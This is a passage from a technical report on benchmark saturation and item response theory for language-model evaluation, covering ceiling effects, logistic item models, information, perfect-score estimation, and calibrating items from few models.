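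The study's sensitivity check replaced √n with n in the saturation index. The ranking of the 60 benchmarks stayed much the same, with a rank correlation of 0.92, but only 18.3% of the benchmarks kept their label on the five-step scale. The index for MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems on which the top five models score between 98.2% and 99.2%, would fall from the default 0.92 to 0.14. The finding that 29 of the 60 benchmarks show high or very high saturation, meaning an index of at least 0.7, therefore depends on the square root, while the relative order of the benchmarks is better supported.

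A high index also does not show whether scores are near 100%. LiveBench has an index of 0.99 with top scores of about 79%, which Akhtar and colleagues describe as stagnation. In *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, Majumdar (2026) sorted benchmarks by task type and found both patterns. Mathematics tests with a high index had nearly perfect top scores, while most writing tests had a high index and top scores well below the maximum. Majumdar's explanation is that good writing depends partly on taste, which no prompt fully specifies.

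When Akhtar and colleagues analysed all the properties together across the 60 benchmarks, test size and age were the most consistent predictors of the index. Larger tests had lower values, partly because the formula gives a lower index for a larger n when the top scores are the same, and partly because having more items is a real advantage. The share of benchmarks with an index of at least 0.7 rose from 42.9% among those up to two years old to 54.5% among those more than five years old, but this trend with age alone was not statistically significant.

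Private test sets showed no advantage over public ones. Akhtar and colleagues conclude that secrecy alone does not prevent saturation, but their sample had only four private benchmarks, too few to rule out a substantial benefit. The comparison of answer formats was better balanced, with 28 benchmarks that offer fixed options and 31 of similar age that require a free answer, and it showed no meaningful difference. Removing the answer options therefore does not guarantee that a benchmark will avoid saturation, although comparing different benchmarks cannot show how better options would affect any one of them. Benchmarks written by experts had lower saturation values than others of similar age.

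### Gains near the ceiling

A ceiling distorts comparisons of progress as well as comparisons of models. Suppose a new prompting method raises a weak model's pass rate from 0.50 to 0.70 and a strong model's from 0.95 to 0.99. The weak model gains 20 percentage points and the strong one only four, but the strong model's failure rate falls by 80% and the weak model's by 40%.

The strong model's gain is the larger one when measured in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of passing divided by the chance of failing. The weak model goes from 0 to 0.85, and the strong one from 2.94 to 4.60, a gain of 1.65. On a 20-item subtest, the strong model's average score would rise from 19 correct answers to 19.8, a change that is easy to miss in a single run.

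Flawed items can also make rapid progress look slow by lowering the highest achievable score. OpenAI described progress on SWE-bench Verified as having slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, a gain of 0.35 in log-odds. If the 82 flawed tasks were impossible and one left them out, the scores would be 89.6% and 96.8%, a gain of 1.25. The second gain is only an illustration, because models have solved some of the flawed tasks.

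Psychologists have discussed this problem for decades in terms of interactions, where the effect of one factor, such as a prompting method, depends on another, such as the model it is applied to. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, imagined a memory experiment in which people's recall fell more between 5 and 20 seconds under one condition than under the other. Whether the larger drop means faster forgetting depends on how the quality of a memory relates to the chance of recalling it. Loftus drew four possible curves for this relationship. Two preserved the difference in forgetting, one removed it and one reversed it.

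If we know only that better memory means better recall, only a crossover interaction supports a firm conclusion. In a crossover, the order of the results under one factor changes with the other. A method would qualify if it helped the weak model and harmed the strong one, or if it put the weak model ahead. The gains from 0.50 to 0.70 and from 0.95 to 0.99 do not qualify. By the same rule, a method that improves the weak model and leaves the strong one unchanged really does affect the two differently. But Loftus assumed that no probability was exactly 0 or 1, and a strong model that scores 100% both times may have improved without its score changing.

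Ordinary statistical software does not detect the problem. If a method adds ten points to every model's true level and the scale stops at 100, a model at 70 rises to 80 but one at 95 rises only to 100, so the method appears to help the weaker model twice as much. Domingue, Kanopka and colleagues (2022) simulated this and related cases in *Ubiquitous Bias and False Discovery Due to Model Misspecification*. Linear models, which treat a point as worth the same everywhere on the scale, produced false interactions even when the limit affected relatively few scores. The same happened with pass-or-fail results, especially when the pass rate was far from 50%.

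In research on depression, an analysis in percentage points found that genetic risk mattered more for people who had experienced trauma, but an analysis of the same data in log-odds found no significant interaction.

Some of these errors have standard remedies. Logistic regression, which works in log-odds, suits pass-or-fail results, and a Tobit model treats a top score as "at least this high". Domingue and colleagues are less hopeful about total scores on tests with too many easy or too many hard items, because equal steps in ability then produce unequal steps in the score, and researchers usually don't know how unequal. Converting scores to log-odds doesn't help with a perfect result either, because a model that goes from 19 to 20 correct answers on a 20-item test has an infinite gain.

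## Difficulty, discrimination and information in item response theory

In item response theory, the chance that a model passes an item depends on the model's ability, θ, and on a few properties of the item. The item's characteristic curve shows how this chance changes with ability. The item can separate models of slightly different ability where the curve is steep, but not where it is flat.

Ability has no natural zero or unit, so analysts usually scale it to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in the group they study, which puts nearly everyone in that group between −3 and 3. An item's difficulty, b, is a position on the same scale.

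### From one parameter to four

The Rasch model describes each item by its difficulty alone:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

Here P is the chance of passing, and its log-odds are θ − b. A model whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a chance of 0.5. The chance is 0.73 one unit above the difficulty, 0.88 two units above and 0.95 three units above, and it falls symmetrically below the difficulty. The curve is a stretched S, steepest in the middle and nearly flat at both ends. All items share this curve, shifted to the left for easy items and to the right for hard ones. Under this item-response model, a tester can estimate ability from the number of correct answers alone, regardless of which items the language model passed.

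The two-parameter model adds discrimination, a, which sets how steep the curve is:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

The slope at θ = b is a/4. *The Basics of Item Response Theory*, a textbook, considers the extreme case of perfect discrimination, where the curve becomes a vertical step. Every model above the step passes and every model below it fails, so the item separates the two groups perfectly but can't separate any two models on the same side. (Some publications use a scale on which the same item's a is smaller by a factor of 1.7, so values from different sources may not be comparable.)

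When items differ in discrimination, a model's estimated ability depends on which items it passes. Briggs's *Person Parameter Estimation in IRT* gives an example with two items, one with discrimination a = 1 and difficulty b = 0, the other with a = 2 and b = 2. A test-taker who passes only the first has an estimated ability of 1.05, and one who passes only the second has an estimate of about 2.1. The second item earns more credit because of its higher discrimination, not its greater difficulty, since the two-parameter estimate depends only on the summed discriminations of the items passed when everyone takes the same items.

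Multiple-choice items need a third parameter, because a weak model can guess correctly. The guessing parameter, c, raises the lower end of the curve:

P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

The guessing parameter c changes the meaning of the difficulty b. At θ = b, the chance of passing is halfway between c and 1, or (1 + c)/2. For an item with c = 0.25, that is 0.625, so b is no longer the ability at which the chance of passing is one half.

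A fourth parameter, d, lowers the upper end of the curve:

P = c + (d − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

If d is 0.95, even the most able model fails the item one time in twenty, perhaps because it makes an occasional mistake or because the scoring rule sometimes rejects a correct answer. Barton and Lord (1981), in *An Upper Asymptote for the Three-Parameter Logistic Item-Response Model*, compared this four-parameter model with the three-parameter one on four sets of student data. The extra parameter improved the fit in only two sets and generally left the students' estimated abilities unchanged, and few testers have used it since.

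The table shows the chance of passing one item with b = −1 under each model. The discrimination is 1 in the Rasch row and 1.5 in the others; c is 0.25 and d is 0.95.

| Model | θ = −4 | θ = −2 | θ = −1 | θ = 0 | θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rasch | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| Two-parameter | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.99 |
| Three-parameter | 0.26 | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| Four-parameter | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.94 |

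Extra parameters always allow a closer fit but don't always improve the analysis. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) fitted all four models to the answers of up to 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks, counting an answer as correct if the benchmark rewarded it. Discriminations within each benchmark varied about tenfold, and a statistical test rejected the Rasch assumption of equal discrimination on all eight. Adding the guessing parameter improved AIC, a criterion that rewards fit and penalises extra parameters, on only one benchmark, and adding the upper limit improved it on none. By BIC, which has a heavier penalty, the Rasch model was best on seven. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues chose the two-parameter model.

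That choice doesn't carry over directly to multiple-choice tests, because the models in this study wrote free responses, so blind guessing among options probably had little effect. On several benchmarks, the four-parameter model also fitted worse than the three-parameter one. This can't happen if the software finds the best fit, so the four-parameter model's poor results are partly due to a failure of estimation.

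Supporters of the Rasch model also object that extra parameters hide faulty items. *Rasch Dichotomous Model vs Birnbaum 3-PL Three-Parameter Logistic Model* points out that a wrong answer key lowers an item's estimated discrimination, whereas under the Rasch model the same item fits badly, which prompts someone to inspect it. The argument is good for a test whose builders can rewrite items until they fit, but weaker for existing benchmarks, where a tenfold spread in discrimination would make many sound items look faulty.

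### What the models assume

All four item response models assume that a single ability governs every item in the test. Under this assumption, a language model with more ability has at least as good a chance of answering each item correctly as one with less. For a subtest about desires, this means that no language model is especially good at one kind of desire question and especially bad at another.

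Language models can violate this badly, even within one task. *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) analysed the answers of 1,348 models on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. In one task, Web of Lies, the correct answer is "Yes" for 122 items and "No" for 128. BgGPT got all the "Yes" items right and all the "No" items wrong, and Hebrew-Gemma did the reverse. Their totals of 122 and 128 would place them close together in the middle of an ability scale, although the pattern is what one would expect if each model gave the same answer to every question.

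The assumption of a single ability is even harder to defend across several benchmarks. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated abilities for their eight benchmarks, and a single factor explained only 47% of the variation in these estimates, while three factors explained 77%. In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) tried both a common scale for six general benchmarks and item-response models with several abilities. Both worked less well than a separate one-ability model for each benchmark.

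Another assumption is local independence, which means that ability accounts for all of the correlation between answers to different items. Answers are correlated across a group of models because more able models pass more items. Among models with the same ability θ, those that pass one item would be no more or less likely to pass another.

Items that share a passage break this assumption, and so do items that share an answer if some models tend to answer "Yes". The ability estimate then looks more precise than it is, just as simple score intervals are too narrow for grouped questions. The estimated discriminations can also be too high. The comparison of the Rasch and three-parameter models notes that duplicating an item raises a, which makes the test appear better.

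Item response models also assume that the curve rises with ability, but a wrong answer key can make it fall. Weak language models may pick the wrongly keyed option by chance, while strong ones avoid it because they know the right answer, so the pass rate approaches zero as ability grows. Item 4 in the invented table of models P to T followed this pattern.

A curve can also fall because the scale doesn't suit the item. OR-Bench-Hard, one of the eight safety benchmarks, rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful, while HarmBench rewards refusing harmful ones. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted one ability to all eight benchmarks, that ability was strongly positively related to success on HarmBench and negatively related to success on OR-Bench-Hard. The single scale mostly measured how readily a model refuses, and models that refuse readily do worse on OR-Bench-Hard, so the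 negative relationship doesn't mean that its items are faulty.

### How much one answer tells

Suppose a tester knows an item's parameters and wants to estimate a model's ability from its answer. Two things determine how much the answer helps. The first is chance variation. A pass-or-fail result with chance P has variance P(1 − P). The other is the slope of the curve, which is how much P changes for a small change in ability. Under the two-parameter model the slope is aP(1 − P). Item information is the square of the slope divided by the variance:

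I = [aP(1 − P)]² / [P(1 − P)] = a²P(1 − P)

Information is greatest at θ = b, where P is one half and I is a²/4. For an item with a = 1.5, *The Basics of Item Response Theory* gives information of 0.56 at the peak, 0.34 one unit away, 0.11 two units away and 0.02 three units away. Using HellaSwag, a commonsense benchmark, Hofmann and colleagues simulated a model whose ability rose steadily from −7 to 7 during training. The most informative items were very easy at the start and very hard at the end.

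Guessing lowers an item's information because a model may pass by luck. With a guessing parameter of c = 0.2, the textbook's item provides 0.375 at θ = b instead of 0.56, and its information peaks slightly above b.

High discrimination makes an item's information curve taller but also narrower, so a sharply discriminating easy item stops being useful for strong models sooner than a less discriminating one does. Three units above its difficulty, an item with a = 1.5 provides information of 0.024, while one with a = 1 provides 0.045, nearly twice as much.

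If answers are locally independent, information adds up, so test information at a given ability is the sum of the item informations there. It converts into a standard error of ability:

SE = 1 / √I

Quadrupling the test information at a given ability halves the standard error there. KR-20 gives one reliability figure for a whole group, but this standard error is calculated separately at each ability, so it shows which models a test can measure precisely.

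### The 20-item subtest

Suppose that all 20 items in the hypothetical subtest have a = 1.5 and b = −1, that models can't get items right by guessing, and that the tester knows these values exactly. In practice, someone has to estimate them from other models' answers. Real items would differ in difficulty, as the nested results of models C, D and E suggest, but identical items keep the arithmetic short. Model A has an ability of 2 and model B has an ability of 3.

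For A, a(θ − b) is 1.5 × 3 = 4.5, so its chance of answering each item correctly is 1/(1 + exp(−4.5)), or 0.989. For B, a(θ − b) is 6 and the chance is 0.9975. The table gives the results for these two abilities and three lower ones.

| Ability | Chance per item | Expected score | Chance of 20/20 | Test information | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.500 | 10.0 | 0.000001 | 11.25 | 0.30 |
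| 0 | 0.818 | 16.4 | 0.02 | 6.71 | 0.39 |
| 1 | 0.953 | 19.1 | 0.38 | 2.03 | 0.70 |
| 2 (model A) | 0.989 | 19.8 | 0.80 | 0.49 | 1.43 |
| 3 (model B) | 0.998 | 19.95 | 0.95 | 0.11 | 3.00 |

A and B differ by one unit of ability, as much as models at −1 and 0. The expected score rises by more than six items between −1 and 0, but by less than a fifth of an item between A and B. B scores higher than A in 19% of cases, lower in 4%, and the same in the rest, including the 76% of cases where both get a perfect score. A significant difference would require one model to miss six items, which is unlikely for either.

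The ceiling is therefore a lack of information at high ability. Each further unit of ability more than doubles the standard error, and B's standard error is three times the standard deviation of abilities in the whole group. The subtest would need 460 items of the same kind to measure A as precisely as it measures a model with an ability of −1, and about 2,000 to measure B that precisely.

A's information would be even lower if the assumptions were violated. It would drop from 0.49 to 0.12 if the items were grouped into five all-or-nothing passages, as in the earlier interval example, or to 0.08 if every item had an upper limit of d = 0.95. In the second case, A would miss about 6% of items, mostly through slips unrelated to its ability.

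The standard error of 1.4 for A's ability is consistent with the usual error bar for a score, which shrinks toward zero near 100%, because the two describe the same data on different scales. Near the ceiling, the score is stable because it barely changes with ability. A's share of correct answers varies little from test to test, with a standard error of 0.023. The curve is so flat at A's ability that a one-unit change in ability would move the share by only about 0.016 if the slope stayed constant. Dividing 0.023 by 0.016 gives the standard error of 1.4.

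The figures of 1.4 and 3.0 are best taken as measures of how little the subtest can reveal about ability, not as literal error bars. The formula 1/√I assumes enough data for the estimates to scatter evenly around the true ability, but A and B usually get a perfect score, for which the standard method gives no usable estimate.

### Ability after a perfect score

Maximum likelihood, the standard method, estimates a model's ability as the value that gives the highest probability of exactly the observed answers. This probability is called the likelihood of that ability. For a score of 19 on the example subtest, the estimate is 0.96, because the expected score at that ability is 19.

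The likelihood of a perfect score is P to the 20th power. Like P, it rises with ability but never reaches 1. It is 0.80 at an ability of 2, 0.95 at 3 and 0.99 at 4. Because a higher ability always fits slightly better, the maximum-likelihood estimate is infinite, compared with 0.96 for 19 correct answers.

According to *The Basics of Item Response Theory*, computer programs handle a perfect score by dropping the test-taker from the analysis and printing a symbol in place of an ability estimate. This does little harm in a school examination such as the Colorado mathematics test that Briggs analyses, where only two of 1,500 students had perfect scores. On SvelteBench, however, it would remove the 31 models tied at 100%, the ones a user choosing the best model most wants to compare.

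A prior keeps the ability estimate finite. If the tester assumes beforehand that abilities follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, very high abilities are improbable. Multiplying this prior by the likelihood gives the posterior, which has a peak because the prior falls quickly at abilities where the likelihood has almost stopped rising. The tester can report either the most probable ability or the posterior mean. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues use the most probable ability with this prior, and Hofmann and colleagues also use the most probable ability.

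The table shows the results for a perfect score on the example subtest under three priors. For comparison, it also shows the most probable ability for a score of 10.

| Prior mean and standard deviation | 20/20: most probable | 20/20: average | 20/20: posterior standard deviation | 10/20: most probable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 1.15 | 1.30 | 0.63 | −0.92 |
| 0 and 2 | 1.79 | 2.30 | 1.15 | −0.98 |
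| 2 and 1 | 2.23 | 2.37 | 0.83 | −0.75 |

For a score of 10, the choice of prior moves the estimate by at most 0.23. For a perfect score, it moves the most probable ability by more than one unit, which is the distance between A and B. A perfect score rules out low abilities, but above 2 the likelihood only rises from 0.80 to 1, so the relative probabilities of high abilities depend almost entirely on the prior. The first row has the smallest posterior standard deviation because its prior gives high abilities little probability, but its average of 1.30 is well below the true ability of both models.

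The problem is worse on shorter tests. *An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth* (2026) examines an easy five-item test taken by 1,000 people, 298 of whom answered every item correctly. On an ability scale from 0 to 1, those 298 people had a posterior mean of 0.67, a most probable ability of 0.75 and a maximum-likelihood estimate of 1.00, so they could be described as having mastered two thirds of the subject or all of it, depending on the estimate used. The paper recommends flagging such maximum-likelihood estimates instead of reporting them as levels of ability.

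Another remedy, weighted likelihood estimation, needs no explicit prior. Maximum-likelihood estimates tend to be too extreme, and Warm (1989), in *Weighted Likelihood Estimation of Ability in Item Response Theory*, derived a weighted version that removes the largest part of this bias. The Winsteps manual page *WMLE = Warm's Weighted Maximum Likelihood Estimation (WLE) = No* describes it as a correction to the raw score. The tester subtracts a small amount from the score and finds the ability whose expected score equals the result. For a perfect score on the example subtest, the correction is 0.48, so the score becomes 19.52 and the ability estimate is 1.48. Linacre (2007), in *Warm's Mean Weighted Likelihood Estimates (WLE) of Rasch Measures*, notes that the weighted and maximum-likelihood estimates usually differ by less than the standard error. A perfect score is an exception because its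 maximum-likelihood estimate is infinite, while its weighted estimate is finite.

In Warm's simulations, this estimate performed better than both maximum likelihood and the most probable ability under a prior, across a wide range of abilities. But for the Rasch and two-parameter models, it is equivalent to using a prior proportional to the square root of the test information. That prior gives more weight to abilities that the test measures well, so the estimate for a perfect score depends heavily on the test. If the 20 items had a difficulty of −2, the estimate would be 0.48 instead of 1.48. With 100 items of difficulty −1, it would be 2.54.

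The usual error bars would be misleading for Warm's estimate of 1.48. The standard error there is 0.98, which gives a 95% interval from −0.44 to 3.39. A model at the lower end of this interval would get a perfect score less than once in a thousand attempts, while a model with an ability of 4, which the interval excludes, would get one 99% of the time.

None of these methods separates A from B when both answer every item correctly, because identical answers to identical items produce identical estimates. A tester who doesn't want to rely on a prior can instead report a lower limit on ability, though a perfect score gives no upper limit. A model with an ability below 0.06 would get 20 out of 20 less than 2.5% of the time. The 0.06 is the Clopper–Pearson lower limit of 0.83 converted to the ability scale.

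## Estimating item parameters from few models

The information figures for the example subtest were calculated as if the tester knew each item's difficulty and discrimination exactly. In practice the tester has to estimate both from the answers of a group of models, a step called calibration. Estimates from a small group are rough, and they are roughest for the easy items that cause a ceiling.

### From answers to parameters

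Calibration starts from a matrix with a row for each model, a column for each item, and a 1 or 0 in each cell for a pass or a fail. Errors in this matrix carry through to every later estimate. For *Model or Scaffold?*, Bulut (2026) collected 168 leaderboard runs of SWE-bench Verified and checked the totals against the reported overall score for the 41 runs that had one. Two files were broken, including one that marked every task as failed for a run with a reported score of 69.6%.

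Some cells may also be empty. LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, has grown over time, and the Stanford AIMS Lab notes that its matrix of 72 models and 1,055 problems is 88.8% full because older models were tested on an earlier set of 713 or 880 problems. An item-response model can use incomplete rows, but it then estimates the difficulty of the newest problems from the newer models' results alone.

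The answers alone do not determine the ability scale. Adding 1 to every ability θ and every difficulty b leaves each difference θ − b, and so every predicted chance of passing, unchanged. In the two-parameter model, doubling every ability and difficulty while halving every discrimination also leaves the predictions unchanged. The tester therefore has to choose an origin and, for the two-parameter model, a unit. Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, fit the Rasch model to nine language models and require their abilities to add up to zero. The usual scale sets the mean ability to 0 and the standard deviation to 1. In both cases, a difficulty of −1 is relative to the group of models tested, and the same item would get a lower number in a stronger group.

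Joint maximum likelihood estimates abilities and item parameters together. It starts with a guess at each model's ability, usually based on its score. It treats these abilities as known and finds the difficulty and discrimination that best explain the answers to each item. It then treats the item parameters as known, re-estimates each model's ability from that model's answers, resets the scale, and repeats until the estimates stop changing. On a short test, this method exaggerates the differences between items. With 20 items, it spreads Rasch difficulties about 5% too far apart. It also cannot give a finite ability estimate for a model with a perfect score.

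Marginal maximum likelihood estimates the item parameters without first estimating each model's ability. It assumes that abilities follow some distribution, usually the normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and averages the likelihood of each model's responses over that distribution. Models with perfect scores can therefore stay in the analysis. The assumed distribution may not fit a group with a few very strong models and many small ones. Wang and colleagues found that joint and marginal estimation put items in nearly the same order of difficulty, with rank correlations of at least 0.991, although each of their nine models answered every item 40 times.

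Bayesian estimation adds a prior for each item parameter and produces a posterior distribution instead of a single number. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) does this with a program that draws 4,000 plausible sets of parameters in four separate chains and checks whether the chains agree. If they do, the program has found the posterior, but the posterior may still be too wide to be useful.

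### How precise a difficulty can be

A school examination may have thousands of test-takers and a few dozen questions, but benchmarks usually have many more items than models. In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) analyse the answers of 29 language models to the 11,435 items in SafetyBench. They hold back ten models for testing and calibrate all the items on the other 19. The 29 models give over 300,000 answers, but the estimates of an item's parameters depend mainly on the answers to that item. Adding items improves the estimates of the models' abilities but does little for the estimates of other items' parameters. A 20-item subtest with 30 models is short of both items and models.

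Under the Rasch model, the chance of passing depends only on θ − b, so an answer gives as much information about the item's difficulty as about the model's ability. That amount is P(1 − P). If the tester knows the abilities, the standard error of a difficulty is

SE(b) = 1 / √(Σ P(1 − P))

where the sum runs over the models. The table gives this standard error for groups in which every model has the same chance of passing the item.

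| Number of models | Chance of passing 50% | Chance of passing 80% | Chance of passing 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.63 | 0.79 | 1.45 |
| 30 | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.84 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.46 |
| 192 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.33 |

If each of 30 models has a 95% chance of passing an item, the 95% confidence interval for the item's difficulty is more than three units wide. It would take 158 such models to measure the difficulty as precisely as 30 models measure that of an item they each have a 50% chance of passing. There is also a 21% chance that all 30 models pass the item, which leaves no usable estimate. These figures understate the uncertainty, because the tester has to estimate the models' abilities too. With 20 Rasch items, the standard error of a model's estimated ability is about 0.45 even when the items are well matched to the model.

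A model helps most in estimating an item's difficulty when the item is neither easy nor hopeless for it. In the example subtest, where every item has a = 1.5 and b = −1, one model with an ability of −1 gives as much information about an item's difficulty as 23 models like A. A calibration group should therefore include weaker models, even if the tester only wants to compare strong ones. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) describes the same problem in research that uses language models to simulate students. When the simulated students differ too little, difficulty estimates crowd together and become unreliable, especially for easy items that nearly all the students pass.

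Discrimination is harder to estimate than difficulty, because it depends on how the pass rate changes from weaker to stronger models. Suppose an item has discrimination a = 1 and difficulty b = 0, and the tester knows the models' abilities, which follow a standard normal distribution. The standard error of a is about 0.83 with 10 models, 0.48 with 30 and 0.19 with 192. With 30 models, the 95% interval runs from about 0.06 to 1.94, and an item at the low end would barely separate weaker models from stronger ones.

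Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, simulated calibrations with 25 to 1,000 models. The errors in the item parameters were roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of models, so halving them takes about four times as many models.

### Infinite estimates

An item that every model passes has no finite difficulty estimate, because lowering the difficulty always makes the passes more probable. For the same reason, a model with a perfect score has no finite ability estimate. When every model fails an item, its estimated difficulty increases without limit.

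If every model above some ability passes an item and every model below it fails, a steeper curve always fits better, because it moves each predicted chance of passing closer to the observed 0 or 1. The best fit is a vertical step with infinite discrimination, and the difficulty could lie anywhere between the abilities of the strongest model that failed and the weakest that passed.

In a small group of models, the stronger ones may all answer an item correctly and the weaker ones all fail it by luck. An ordinary item with a = 1.5 and b = 0 splits five models with abilities of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 this way 74% of the time, and ten models spaced evenly from −2.25 to 2.25 35% of the time. *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* (2026) fits the two-parameter model to 29 models' answers on part of Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard academic questions.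 Depending on the starting values, between 14% and 26% of the items had discriminations above 5, which the analysis capped at 5. The cap keeps later calculations finite, but an item with a = 5 still has 25 times the peak information of an item with a = 1. Items that split the 29 models perfectly by chance would therefore look like the best in the test.

In the example subtest, every item has one of these two problems. Models A to E pass nested sets of items, so nine items have no finite difficulty and the other 11 split the five models perfectly. As a result, joint maximum likelihood gives no finite estimate for any model or item. Once the tester removes the nine items, A and B have passed everything that remains and E has failed everything, so the tester must remove those three models too. C and D have the same result on eight of the 11 remaining items, so those items must also be removed.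 C passes the other three and D fails them, so neither model has a finite estimate.

### What priors add

Priors keep item parameters finite, just as they do abilities. Testers usually choose a normal prior for difficulty and a log-normal prior for discrimination, so discrimination is always positive and its logarithm is normally distributed. An item-response model with this prior cannot represent an item whose curve falls with ability, and will give such an item a discrimination near zero. Testers should therefore check for negative item–rest correlations before fitting the model.

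In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) fitted the two-parameter model to the results of 24 language models on ProofGrid, a benchmark of logical proofs. They used joint estimation with normal priors on ability, difficulty and the logarithm of discrimination. They first dropped the items that every model passed or every model failed, then alternated between small corrections to the item parameters and to the abilities. After each round they rescaled the abilities to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and they kept every discrimination within fixed limits. On one task, the abilities ran from −1.78 for GPT-4o to 2.14 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They say that the procedure makes the estimates more stable but does not solve the basic problem of having too few models.

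Ranking the models by estimated ability on that task gave the same order as ranking them by score, except that it separated two tied models. This is weak evidence that the item parameters are right, since a weighted count of passes over hundreds of items will usually give much the same order as a plain count. Under the Rasch model, such agreement is no evidence at all, because the model guarantees it whenever all the models answer the same items. For example, Vasileva (2026) reports in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* that a Rasch calibration with 15 models and 2,952 prompts preserved the ranking exactly.

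With few models, the estimates depend heavily on the prior. Suppose log a has a prior mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, which puts 95% of discriminations between about 0.4 and 2.7. For an item with a = 1 and b = 0, the data then get about 27% of the weight in the estimate of log a with 10 models, 52% with 30 and 87% with 192. The estimate depends even more on the prior when every model passes the item. If 30 models with an ability of 0 all pass, the item's most probable difficulty is −2.4 when the prior for difficulty has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and −3.5 when the standard deviation is 2.

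Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested their priors by splitting the models in half. They had up to 192 models, with one answer per model per item, and used marginal maximum likelihood with a log-normal prior on discrimination and a normal prior on the intercept, which is the log-odds of passing at an ability of 0. They calibrated the items separately on each half, took the 25 items with the highest discriminations in the first half, and measured how much of that discrimination remained in the second. Without priors, an average of 28% remained over ten random splits on AdvBench, another test of refusing harmful requests, and 38% on HarmBench. With priors, the averages were 68% and 76%.

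Most of the loss without priors is probably a winner's curse. Choosing the 25 highest estimates favours items that split the first half of the models neatly by luck, and the luck does not carry over to the second half. High retention does not prove that the estimates are accurate, because a prior strong enough to give every item a discrimination of 1 would produce retention of 100%. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues report that their priors left most of the discriminations unchanged, so overly strong priors are a less likely explanation for the high retention. Even so, the selected items lost between a quarter and a third of their apparent discrimination, with about 96 models in each half.

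### Simulating from the fit

Simulation allows a tester to check estimates directly against known true parameters. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) simulated answers based on six benchmarks under 18,000 conditions. They compared marginal maximum likelihood, Bayesian sampling, a faster Bayesian approximation, and a neural network. The classical methods could become unworkable on large benchmarks. The more scalable methods could give unreliable item estimates and rankings when there were few models or when abilities were not normally distributed. A 20-item subtest is small enough for the classical methods, so its tester doesn't need the others.

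According to Bulut, the study found that 30 test-takers are too few to recover item parameters well, and it advises testers to simulate from their own fitted model. The tester treats the estimates as true and generates an artificial response matrix with the same number of models and items. The tester then calibrates that matrix and compares the new estimates with the values used to generate it. Repeating this a few hundred times shows how large the errors typically are for a test of that size.

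Bulut followed the advice with 160 simulated leaderboards that resembled SWE-bench Verified. Each had 15 models, six scaffolds and 200 or 500 tasks. Either 30% or 60% of the 90 possible model-scaffold pairs had a run, which gave about 27 or 54 test-takers. The estimated difficulties correlated at 0.96 with the true ones. Because the true difficulties had a standard deviation of 1.5, that correlation still leaves a typical error of about 0.4, close to what the standard-error formula gives for 30 models.

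The good result also applies only to item difficulties, since Bulut's model gives every item the same discrimination. The simulated answers followed that model exactly, as they always do in this kind of check, so the check measures the error from having few language models but not any error from using the wrong item-response model.

### Models that are not independent

All these standard errors treat each model as an independent test-taker. Models from one developer often share training data and methods, and some start from the same trained parameters, so they may pass and fail the same items for reasons other than ability. *OpenGameEval* (Turkel, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models from four families on game-development tasks. Differences between the families account for 72% of the variance in the models' pass rates, compared with an average of 25% for random groups of the same sizes.

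Families can also differ in which items they pass. Takayama and Shimizu analysed answers to MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects. In high-school government and politics, models derived from Mistral formed a separate band, with estimated abilities that differed from those of other models with similar average scores. This happens when a family does well on a different mix of items.

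Suppose 30 models come from six families of five and, after allowing for ability, two models from the same family have a correlation of 0.5 in their results on an item. The 30 models are then equivalent to only 30/(1 + 4 × 0.5), or 10, independent models, and the standard error for an item with a 50% chance of passing rises from 0.37 to 0.63. The correlation also inflates agreement in a split-half check if models from the same family end up in both halves. Keeping each family in one half makes the check stricter.

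Repeated runs of one model are even less independent. They improve the estimate of that model's chance of passing an item, but as Takayama and Shimizu point out, they do not add respondents. With nine models and 40 runs each, as in Wang and colleagues' study, the formula gives a standard error of 0.11 for an item with a 50% chance of passing. But if each model finds the item easier or harder than the Rasch model predicts, typically by one unit, the item's difficulty for models in general stays uncertain by 1/√9, or 0.33, however many runs the tester adds.

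Leaderboard entries with the same name may not be true repeats, because they can differ in software version or number of attempts. Bulut predicted 24 SWE-bench Verified runs from other runs of the same model in the same scaffold. The predicted scores were off by 4.6 percentage points on average, but the 95% intervals for ability contained the actual value only 58% of the time.

### Probabilities instead of passes

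For some language models, the tester can get the probability assigned to each option of a multiple-choice item, as well as a pass or fail. If the tester scales these probabilities to add up to 1, the probability of the correct option is a fractional response between 0 and 1. A and B might both choose "proud" for the boy in the piano item, A with a probability of 0.60 and B with 0.99. An item that every model passes can then have a finite difficulty and distinguish between models again.

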